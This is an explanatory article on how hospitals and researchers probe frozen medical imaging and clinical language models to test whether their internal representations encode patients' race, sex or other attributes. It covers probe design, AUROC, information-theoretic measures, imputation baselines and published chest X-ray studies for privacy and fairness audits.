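# Probing clinical models for race, sex and other sensitive attributes: what the test shows about privacy and fairness

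## What a probe is and why hospitals would run one

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal calculations contain. A tester takes the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer and trains a second, much smaller classifier, called the probe, to predict some other fact from them. In medicine, the network usually detects disease, and the probe usually predicts a patient's sex, age, recorded race or a similar attribute.

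*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports a typical result. The researchers trained a network to detect 14 conditions, using only the X-rays and disease labels. They then stopped training the network and fitted a small classifier to predict each patient's sex from the numbers the network computed internally for each X-ray. On patients whose images had not been used in any of the training, the classifier scored above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

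### Layers and representations

A deep network is a series of layers. The first layer transforms the image's pixel values into a list of numbers, and each later layer transforms the previous layer's list into a new one. The multipliers in these transformations are the network's weights, which training adjusts. Glocker and colleagues used a standard design, DenseNet-121, whose penultimate layer produces 1,024 numbers for each image. For each of the 14 conditions, the last layer multiplies each of the 1,024 numbers by its own weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability.

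The list at the penultimate layer is the network's representation of that image. All 14 predictions are computed from this list, so it must contain the information each one requires, but ordinary training doesn't prevent it from containing other information too. A language model similarly computes a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a developer can use the last token's list, or the average of all the lists, to represent a whole clinical note. A representation stored or shared for reuse outside the model is called an embedding.

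Before training the probe, the tester freezes the network so its weights no longer change. Otherwise the network could learn to pick out sex while the probe was training, and the result would describe a different network from the one the hospital uses.

### Fitting a linear probe, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray model's representations carry the patient's sex. It runs each X-ray through the frozen model, saves the resulting list of 1,024 numbers, and attaches the sex recorded in the patient's file. If a patient has several X-rays, the hospital can average the lists into one, as *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) did for its probes.

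It then splits the data by patient into a part for fitting and a part for testing. Two X-rays of the same person look alike, so if one landed in each part, the probe could score well by matching the person and reusing the label, without having found any general signal of sex. Glocker and colleagues kept all of a patient's scans on one side of the split. In CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, that left 25,730 patients for training and 12,866 for the final test.

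The fitting itself is a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of 1,024 numbers for one patient, $w$ holds one weight for each of them, and $b$ is a single offset. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $p$ is the estimated probability that the patient is female. A computer chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. This pushes $p$ towards 1 for the women in the fitting set and towards 0 for the men. For an attribute with more than two categories, $w$ becomes a matrix $W$ with one row per category, and the softmax function replaces $\sigma$ so that the probabilities sum to 1.

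Last, the hospital applies the fitted probe to the patients it set aside. If the probe predicts their sex better than chance, the representation encodes sex.

A linear probe has the same form as the model's own last layer. Glocker and colleagues ran theirs by replacing the disease-prediction layer with a new one fitted to predict sex. The probe therefore shows what a last layer could compute from the representation if it had different weights. The actual last layer was trained to predict disease, and its weights may or may not pick up the same pattern, so a model can encode an attribute without using it. A model uses an attribute if removing or altering that attribute inside the model changes the clinical prediction, and fitting a probe doesn't test this.

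Some testers replace the logistic regression with a small neural network, often called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe. Its extra layer between the representation and the answer lets it respond to combinations of numbers. Suppose sex showed up only in whether two of the numbers matched (both high or both low). A weighted sum would miss this, but a small network could find it. The drawback is that the network is far more flexible. On a representation of 768 numbers, a linear probe for sex has 769 adjustable values, while a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, the size Askari and Golnari used in one of their tests, has about 197,000.

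Researchers disagree about how flexible a probe should be. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), a study of frozen language models on health records, uses a linear probe so that a good score reflects the representation and not the probe's flexibility. That makes sense for studying the model, but someone worried about disclosure has less reason to assume that a determined outsider will use only logistic regression. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, an audit for disclosure, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used both linear and more flexible probes.

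### Reading the score

The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one.

Suppose the probe estimates the probability that each person in the test set is female. It gives the three women 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two men 0.6 and 0.2. The woman has the higher score in five of the six woman–man pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The exception is the woman at 0.4 paired with the man at 0.6. A tie counts as half a pair, so a probe that gives everybody the same score gets 0.5.

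Accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the others. In the CheXpert sample, 78% of the scans came from patients who identify as White. A classifier that answered "White" every time would be right 78% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5. When there are several categories, testers often compute an AUROC for each category against the rest and average them. Others draw a test set with equal numbers from each group so that accuracy is no longer misleading. Liu and colleagues did this with five race categories, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

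### Where the method came from

The term *probe* goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They wanted to see how an image classifier builds up its answer, so they fitted linear probes at successive layers to predict the same categories as the network itself. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily, from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block of layers. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without changing what they measure. They also remarked that a probe need not predict what the network was trained to predict, and could be used to look for information about any factor.

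Two years later Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether networks trained on tweets encode the writer's race, gender and age. They trained small networks on innocuous tasks, such as telling positive from negative sentiment, and balanced the data so that the task label was uncorrelated with the writer's group. Then they trained a second network, the "attacker", to predict the group from the frozen representations. It identified race correctly 64.5% of the time from the sentiment model, and 71.5% of the time from a model that predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. They called an attribute "leaked" if a classifier could recover it and "guarded" if none could. People still describe the method in terms of attack and leakage, even where there is no attacker.

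Their race labels came from a statistical model that guessed each author's group from location and word choice. Clinical studies have better labels, though not as good as one might assume.

### What "race" means in these studies

A probe for race needs a race label for every patient. This label comes from the hospital's records and is an administrative category, not a biological measurement. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, defined race as a social, political and legal construct that depends on how others see a person and how the person self-identifies. They distinguished it from genetic ancestry and used patients' self-reported race.

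The race label in a patient's file can also be wrong. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) asked 4,333 parents at three Michigan health systems to state their child's race, and compared the answers with the file. The two matched exactly for 41% to 78% of the children, depending on the system. The entry in the file could come from registration staff, check-in staff or the patient portal, and staff who felt awkward asking might enter their best guess. Some of the mismatch came from differences in the available categories, since one system offered 6 and another 49. After the researchers merged the categories into five or six broad groups, agreement rose to between 79% and 88%.

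When the file listed a child as Black, the parent agreed at least 97% of the time. But of the children whose parents described them as Black, the files listed only 71% to 91% as Black. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a similar result, in which health records listed 70.9% of self-identified Black patients as Black. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* reports that self-reported race differed from the record for 13% of 117 surveyed patients.

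A race probe learns to predict the race recorded in a patient's file, so some of its apparent mistakes will be errors in the file. Where a clerk guessed a patient's race by looking, the label describes how the patient appeared to the clerk. Race was unknown for 28% of patients in the version of CheXpert that Gichoya and colleagues used, and a probe study shows little about those patients.

### Who can get at the numbers

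The same probe score can matter a great deal or very little, depending on who holds what.

Often the representation never leaves the hospital's system, where it exists briefly while the model runs or is stored on a server the hospital controls. Most people who could read it could also open the patient's chart, where sex and race appear in plain text, so they would learn nothing new from a successful probe. But Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals may keep vectors from a note-summarising model in logs, search indexes or monitoring tools, under looser controls than the notes, and that an analyst or auditor with access to the logs may have no right to read the notes.

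The situation changes when the hospital sends embeddings to a partner or vendor, perhaps because embeddings seem safer to share than images. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a recipient could infer patients' sex if the model that produced the embeddings is public and the recipient has brain scans of other people whose sex is known. The recipient can compute embeddings for those scans, fit a probe to predict sex, and apply it to the hospital's embeddings without seeing the hospital's scans or any patient names. How much the recipient learns also depends on what came with the embeddings. If an embedding comes with a diagnosis of prostate cancer, predicting that the patient is male reveals nothing new.

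Finally, the developer may release the model's weights for anyone to download. The weights do not include any patient's representation. People who download the model can compute representations only for images they already have, and anything a probe finds in those could have been worked out from the images themselves. The risk is to people whose records were used in training, because a model often behaves slightly differently on data it trained on. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) exploited this difference in two openly available chest X-ray models. The attack needed only the models' predictions, so a model that the public can only query online is open to the same attack.

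Each of these routes has its own name for the harm:

- Attribute inference is learning a sensitive fact about a person from data or a model that does not state it.
- Re-identification is attaching a person's identity to a record that came without one.
- Membership inference is finding out whether a person's record was in a model's training data.

A probe for sex or race tests attribute inference, not re-identification or membership inference. Unlike attribute inference, re-identification requires a reference collection with names attached. Membership inference shows whether a person's data was used to train a model. This may be harmless if the model was trained on the general population, but it can also reveal a diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work. Anyone who can show that a person's blood tests were in its training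 data has learned that the person has cancer.

### The two worries

The privacy concern is about who receives the model's stored vectors. Liu and colleagues describe a service provider, analyst or auditor who is allowed to handle the vectors but not to read the notes or the demographic fields. If the hospital assumes the vectors reveal nothing about individuals, and a probe recovers race from them, the hospital has disclosed information it meant to withhold. This is a privacy problem even if nobody acts maliciously and the model's medical output is fair.

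The fairness worry is about the patient the model is diagnosing. Gichoya and colleagues started from earlier findings that chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male ones. Their own experiments showed that networks can learn to recognise self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe is nearly impossible. Combining these findings, they wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes" for different racial groups. If that is right, a model may be using race to classify a lung as healthy or diseased, and the doctor reading the same image has no way to notice.

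Their paper did not test that last step, and they acknowledged that they had established no new disparities. Glocker and colleagues challenged the inference directly. They argued that a positive probe result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute, like a diagnostic test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false positives. Their best evidence was a network trained on everyday photographs and no medical images. A probe on its representations also predicted sex from chest X-rays, with an AUROC above 0.90. A network can evidently have features that happen to distinguish men from women without having learned anything about patients.

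A hospital might run a probe to check for privacy risks before it sends embeddings to a vendor, or for bias before it starts using a diagnostic model. Probes are easy to run because the hospital already has the labels and the fitting takes little computing. But one probe score may not answer both questions. Askari and Golnari measured encoding, diagnostic gaps and membership inference on the same chest X-ray models, and the three did not rise and fall together. This is at odds with an argument they describe for treating the two problems as one: if a representation encodes who the patient is, the patient should be easier to single out, and the model should be able to use the same information as a shortcut to biased predictions, so removing it would fix both.

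## What a probe score can prove: the theory

A frozen network computes its representation of a patient only from that patient's image or note, so the representation can't contain more information about race or sex than the input did. This is the data processing inequality, and it limits what a successful probe can show about a model.

### Why a representation adds no information

Write $X$ for the image or note, $R$ for its representation and $A$ for the attribute. The entropy $H(A)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about $A$ before looking at anything. If half the patients are women, the entropy of sex is 1 bit. $H(A \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after studying $X$ as thoroughly as possible, and the mutual information is the difference between the two:

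$$I(A;X) = H(A) - H(A \mid X)$$

Because $R$ is a fixed function of $X$, the inequality gives

$$I(A;R) \le I(A;X)$$

If a woman's X-ray and a man's X-ray matched in every pixel, the network would compute the same list of numbers for both, and no probe could tell them apart.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a perfect probe of BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into lists of numbers, would teach a researcher about language and nothing about BERT. Two different sentences almost certainly get different lists, so in principle somebody could work backwards from the lists to the sentence. The lists therefore contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. By the same reasoning, a perfect race probe on note embeddings would measure how much the notes reveal about race.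 X-ray networks are a little different because they reduce a whole image to perhaps 1,024 numbers and may lose information. A race probe that succeeds on such a network shows that the image contained the signal and that the network kept at least some of it.

### Usable information

How well a real, imperfect probe does depends on the form the information takes. Suppose a hospital encrypts a patient's note. Unlimited computing power could break the cipher, so the encrypted note has the same mutual information with the patient's race as the original. Yet a logistic regression fitted to encrypted notes would do no better than chance at predicting race.

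Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a definition around this gap. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of classifiers that the observer is able to use, for instance all logistic regressions. Then they take the lowest average cross-entropy that any classifier in the set can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](A)\right]$$

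Here $f[R](A)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ gives to the patient's true attribute after reading the representation. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity for a classifier that gets no input and has to rely on overall frequencies. The usable information is what the representation saves:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to A) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R)$$

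Fitting a logistic regression minimises this average, so a tester can estimate the number with almost no extra work. With equal numbers of women and men, guessing without the representation gives an average loss of 1 bit per patient. If a linear probe's average loss on new patients is 0.3 bits, then linear classifiers can extract about 0.7 bits of information about sex from the representation. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

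Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow with processing, as it does when someone decrypts the note. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to testing datasets, notes that embeddings are easier to learn from than n-grams (short runs of words), although they contain no new information. A hospital that sends embeddings instead of X-rays therefore discloses no more information in total, but it may disclose the race signal in a form that a much simpler classifier can detect.

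Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may encode something in such a non-linear form that the total information is high but the usable information is low. In the earlier example, where sex shows only in whether two numbers match (both high or both low), the usable information about sex can be 0 bits for a logistic regression and a full bit for a small neural network. So a claim that a representation encodes race is always relative to some kind of classifier.

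### The dispute over probe size

This leaves the tester to choose the classifier, and researchers on language models have argued about that choice since 2019. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a flexible probe might learn the task itself, so that its score would be wrongly credited to the representation. They tested probes that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, using representations from ELMo, a pretrained language model. For comparison, they created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags follow no grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising the tag for each word.

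They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was far better at memorising random tags, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real task may have come from its capacity. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

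Pimentel and colleagues replied that a good probe can't "just learn the task" without help from the representation. Whatever probe $q$ the tester fits, its expected cross-entropy $H_q(A \mid R)$ is at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, so

$$I(A;R) \ge H(A) - H_q(A \mid R)$$

Every probe gives a lower bound, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, a tester should always use the best-performing probe, whatever its size. Another objection to the control task is that it rewards probes for being bad at memorising, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds a practical difficulty. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. That led the researchers to question whether random labels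 really rule out any help from the representation. Their doubt is reasonable, because a representation usually contains the word's identity, which is all that the random tags depend on.

Control tasks have nevertheless stayed in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the check on whether a high probe score reflects the representation.

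The original control needs changing for clinical probes. It works on text because the same words appear in both the training and test sentences, but if the tester splits the data by patient, no patient appears in both sets. A probe of any size trained on random patient labels will then score about 0.5 on new patients, because nothing it learned in training applies to them. Scanners, wards and hospital sites do appear in both sets, so a probe could identify the scanner and predict whichever race is most common among the people it scans.

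*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a language model's chain of reasoning will lead to success. States from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. A hospital could use the second control by shuffling the recorded race among patients from the same scanner. If the real probe scores no higher than the shuffled one, it was probably predicting race from the scanner.

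### Strong probes for privacy, weak ones for structure

The two sides of this dispute are answering different questions. In a privacy audit, the recipient picks the classifier, so the hospital needs the strongest probe it can train to get the tightest lower bound on what the recipient could extract. If any probe predicts race well on new patients, the information is there and someone can extract it. A failed probe doesn't rule this out, because a better one may still succeed.

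Xu and colleagues showed that a single weak test can mislead. On three datasets common in fairness research, they trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one kind of neural network, then tried to recover the attribute with other kinds. The features generally hid the attribute from the kind of network used in training but not from the others.

A weaker probe, ideally a linear one, is better for studying how a diagnostic model works, because a linear probe has the same form as the model's last layer. A strong probe might recover race from a pattern that the last layer can't use. That result matters for disclosure but is little evidence of how the model reaches its diagnosis. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal whether later computations can easily use the information. They caution that nobody had a rigorous measure of that ease, and that the number of layers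 in a probe is a poor substitute.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend so heavily on picking the right probe. Imagine that Alice has the patients' representations and their recorded sex, while Bob has only the representations. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block uncompressed. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent and carry on until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ categories and the patients divided into blocks $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_S$, the total length is

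$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(a_m \mid r_m)}$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of patients in the first block, and $q_{j-1}(a_m \mid r_m)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$ gives to patient $m$'s true label $a_m$ after reading the representation $r_m$.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patients, half of them women. With one representation, a probe gives the correct sex a probability of 0.9 after training on only 100 patients. Encoding the sex labels takes 1 bit each for those 100 patients and about 0.15 bits each for the other 900, or roughly 237 bits in total. With a second representation, the probe does no better than chance until it has trained on 800 patients, after which it does just as well as the first, so the labels take about 830 bits. Both probes finish with the same accuracy, but the description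 lengths show that the signal in the first representation is much easier to find.

On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov found that a probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones. Description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, and description length ranked them correctly in all ten. A second version of the method, which penalizes large probes instead of the need for many examples, gave similar results. It also pruned the probe during training, leaving hidden layers of 33 and 49 units for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

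For an audit, the first version corresponds to the practical question of how many patients of known race a recipient needs before the probe starts to work. A vendor with 50 labelled patients may learn much less from the same embeddings than one with 50,000.

### What the recipient could have guessed anyway

A probe may also succeed by predicting something the recipient already knows, such as the sex of prostate cancer patients. Imputation means guessing an attribute from facts the recipient may already have, without using the representation.

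*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares the two. One of its datasets has 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and the researchers trained a network on 50,000 of them to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker knows everything in a patient's record except ethnicity and tries to identify the Hispanic patients, about 28% of the total. An imputation attacker has no access to the network and trains a classifier on whatever complete records it has. A black-box attacker can also query the network. A white-box attacker can also read the network's internal activations, and uses the ten neurons that correlate most strongly with Hispanic ethnicity, so this attack is similar to a probe.

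The table gives the share of correct guesses among the 100 patients each attacker was most confident about.

| Complete records the attacker has | Imputation | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An attacker with 5,000 records gains almost nothing from the network. For an attacker with 50, reading its activations doubles the share of correct guesses, because the network had learned patterns about the Texas population that the attacker lacked. Differentially private training didn't stop the attack because it limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, and these patterns don't depend on any one person.

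An embedding can reveal more than this, because it is computed from the patient's own image, which the recipient may never have seen. The comparison with imputation still applies, and for a single diagnosis it has a simple formula.

### The imputation ceiling

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, ask how high an AUROC someone can reach from the diagnosis alone. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of one group who have the diagnosis and $\pi_0$ the share of everyone else, and suppose $\pi_1$ is larger. The best available score is 1 for patients with the diagnosis and 0 for those without. Now draw one patient from each group at random. The first patient scores higher if they have the diagnosis and the second doesn't, which happens with probability $\pi_1(1-\pi_0)$. They tie if both have it or neither does, and a tie counts half. So

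$$\text{AUROC} = \pi_1(1-\pi_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\pi_1\pi_0 + (1-\pi_1)(1-\pi_0)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_1 - \pi_0)$$

If the diagnosis is rarer in the first group, the guesser reverses the score. The imputation ceiling is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|\pi_1 - \pi_0|$.

In CheXpert, 33% of Black patients' scans are labelled with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), compared with about 41% of other patients' scans. Because the difference is 8 points, this label alone can distinguish Black patients from the rest with an AUROC of at most 0.54. The probe that Glocker and colleagues fitted to a frozen disease model reached about 0.78 on the same task.

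A score above the ceiling proves that the representation contains information about race beyond what the diagnosis provides. If it contained none, then among patients with effusion, the representations of Black patients would have the same distribution as those of other patients, and the same would hold among patients without it. Anyone who knew the diagnosis could then predict race just as well from a random representation drawn from patients with that diagnosis as from the real one, so no probe could score above the ceiling.

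The 0.54 reflects knowledge of only one diagnosis, but a recipient may know more. In CheXpert, the mean age per scan is 56 for Black patients, 64 for White patients and 61 for Asian patients. If ages are normally distributed with the reported standard deviation of 17 years, age alone would give an AUROC of about 0.62. That is well below 0.78, but it is a fairer comparison than 0.54 if the hospital sends ages along with the embeddings. If the recipient knows several facts, there is no such simple formula, so the tester has to train a classifier on those facts and use its score as the baseline.

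### Leakage below the ceiling

An embedding can contain information about a sensitive attribute beyond what the diagnosis provides, even when a probe doesn't score above the ceiling. He and colleagues show this with a small example. Suppose that half the patients have a disease, half are women, and sex and disease are unrelated. The embedding is a single number, 1 if the patient is a woman or has the disease but not both, and 0 otherwise. The number alone gives no information about sex, so every probe scores 0.5. But anyone who also knows the diagnosis can use the number to work out every patient's sex.

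The measure that catches this is the conditional AUROC. The tester compares only patients with the same diagnosis, computes an AUROC within each diagnosis group, and averages the results:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{d} v_d \, \text{AUROC}(A \mid D = d), \qquad v_d = \frac{n_{d1}\,n_{d0}}{\sum_u n_{u1}\,n_{u0}}$$

Here $D$ is the diagnosis, and $n_{d1}$ and $n_{d0}$ are the numbers of patients with and without the attribute in diagnosis group $d$, so each group is weighted in proportion to the number of pairs it supplies. Imputation gets exactly 0.5 because everyone in a group has the same diagnosis. A conditional AUROC that exceeds 0.5 on new patients by more than sampling noise means there is conditional leakage.

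Their main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The diagnosis is pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so the ceiling is 0.886. After the researchers applied a standard concept erasure method to the embeddings, their attack scored 0.804. Because that is below the ceiling, a hospital comparing the two would have declared the embeddings safe. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker still detected the tubes with an AUROC of 0.771.

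This did not show in the overall score because the diagnosis and the tube are closely correlated. If you pick one patient with a tube and one without, their diagnoses differ about 80% of the time. The overall AUROC therefore depends mostly on how the attack ranks patients with different diagnoses, and the erasure had disrupted that ranking.

The association is much weaker in CheXpert. About 53% of the pairs made up of a Black patient's scan and someone else's share the same effusion label. Even if the probe ranked every other pair correctly, it would need a conditional score of at least about 0.58 on the same-label pairs to reach 0.78 overall.

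A conditional AUROC of 0.5 doesn't rule out attribute leakage either. The attack may have been too weak, or averaging may have hidden a high score in one small diagnosis group, so He and colleagues advise using non-linear attackers and reporting each group separately.

### From AUROC to individual patients

AUROC doesn't depend on how common a group is, so it is useful for comparing attributes but is a poor measure of what a recipient learns about one patient. A probe with an AUROC of 0.78 can flag roughly 70% of the target group while wrongly flagging 30% of everyone else. Black patients account for about 7% of the scans in CheXpert, or 70 in every 1,000. The probe would flag 49 of those 70 scans, along with 279 of the other 930, so only about 15% of the flagged scans would come from Black patients. A flagged scan is therefore about twice as likely as an average scan to come from a Black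 patient, but a recipient who assumed that it did would be wrong about six times out of seven.

A recipient can do better by flagging only the highest scores. If the probe's scores follow bell curves, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of scans from other patients would catch about 11% of scans from Black patients, and about 45% of the flags would be correct. Jayaraman and Evans judged attacks by their most confident guesses because an attacker can identify a few members of a minority with some confidence even when the average accuracy looks harmless.

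Sex is much easier to infer, because the groups are closer in size and the probes are more accurate. Women account for 41% of the CheXpert scans. At an AUROC of 0.90, a probe can flag about 82% of women's scans while wrongly flagging 18% of men's, and about three quarters of its flags are right. At 0.99, it can flag 95% of women's scans while wrongly flagging 5% of men's, and 93% of its flags are right. The recipient can then treat the probe's output as a nearly complete sex column for the dataset.

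## Probing medical imaging models

Gichoya and colleagues trained most of their networks to predict recorded race from images, so their best-known scores measure how much an image reveals about race. Only a probe on a frozen diagnostic network shows how much that network encodes about race, and how to interpret the probe's score depends on what the tester compares it with.

### How much the images reveal

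On chest X-rays of new patients from the same hospitals, the race networks scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Networks trained on one hospital's X-rays and tested on another's still scored at least 0.91. The scores were 0.91 on neck X-rays, 0.87 and 0.90 on chest CT scans from outside collections, and 0.81 on mammograms. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) compared a linear probe on a frozen chest X-ray model with three radiologists and found that the probe predicted patients' demographics more accurately.

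To find out which features the networks were using, Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from each physical difference that might explain the result, without using the image.

| What the classifier had | AUROC for race | Network with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Diagnostic labels | 0.52–0.61 | 0.94–0.98 |
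| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64–0.65 | above 0.95 |

None of these predicts race nearly as well as the image does. The networks also had high AUROCs within narrower groups, from 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body mass index and from 0.91 to 0.95 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Because bone density differs on average between Black and White patients, the researchers clipped the brightest pixels, where bone shows up. The network still identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital.

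The researchers then degraded the images. The networks usually scored almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise the images as X-rays, but the networks could still predict race.

A network trained on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases scored 0.75, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 after ordinary training. The drop may mean that networks had been using disease to detect race, but it doesn't prove this, because balancing a dataset usually means discarding patients, and networks do worse with less data. Still, the paper's claim that race detection is "not due to proxies" goes further than its tests. They show that no listed cue explains the result alone, and that one combination of them doesn't either. Many faint cues could together explain it, and the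 researchers acknowledged that these and other features together might be partly responsible.

### Brightness and scanner settings

A grayscale histogram counts how many pixels have each shade of gray and ignores where they are. Classifiers trained on these counts alone can predict recorded race from chest X-rays, so part of the signal does not depend on the shape of the ribs or heart. Gichoya and colleagues similarly found that networks did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

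The shades in an X-ray depend on the patient's body, but also on the voltage, the exposure and the software that processes the image. Gichoya and colleagues thought it unlikely that networks were predicting race by recognising the scanner. Networks trained on images from a single machine type or a single site predicted race about as well, and they wrote that CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR patients were all scanned in the same locations, using the same processes.

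That second argument is doubtful for the Boston data. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports that 60.5% of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR came from portable machines, which staff bring to the bedside, and that the collection leans towards intensive-care and emergency patients. Bedside X-rays look different from those of patients who can stand, so the network could pick up any association between recorded race and who gets a bedside X-ray.

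*Drop the shortcuts*, a study of chest X-rays and MRI scans, reports that training on altered copies of the images (image augmentation) makes race and other demographics harder to detect and improves fairness. This suggests that some of the race signal is in incidental properties of the images.

If an audit done elsewhere finds a signal that comes from anatomy, a hospital will probably see the same signal in its own patients, but a signal that comes from scanner settings may vanish or change direction with different equipment.

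### A new last layer on a disease model

Gichoya and colleagues also ran a frozen test. They could predict race from a disease model's representations, and concluded that diagnostic models risk building race into their decisions. Glocker and colleagues repeated the test on the same CheXpert patients with four networks of the same design. One had learned to detect disease from all patients, and another had learned it from White patients only. The third had learned to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a public image collection, and the fourth had random weights and no training. The team froze each network and fitted a new last layer to predict race.

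| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Each column gives the AUROC for telling that group from the other two. The photograph network matched the disease networks, as it had for sex. So did the White-only network, which had no racial differences to learn from. A tester should therefore expect a score of about 0.78 from any competent image network of this kind, and that score is not evidence that learning to detect disease taught the network to recognise race.

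A linear probe identifies Black patients with an AUROC of 0.67 even when the network has learned nothing (last row). The network's random weights convert each X-ray into 1,024 numbers without selecting for any feature. Training the network on photographs raises the AUROC by 0.11, and training it on disease adds nothing measurable beyond that.

These probes also recover much less than the images contain. Gichoya and colleagues reached 0.98 on CheXpert by training the whole network to predict race. When Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, it scored about 0.17 higher than the probes for race and 0.07 higher for sex. The disease network has either lost much of the race signal or kept it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

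For a privacy audit, the 0.78 counts whatever its origin. The baselines matter when a tester wants to draw a conclusion about the model.

### Three ways two tasks can be related

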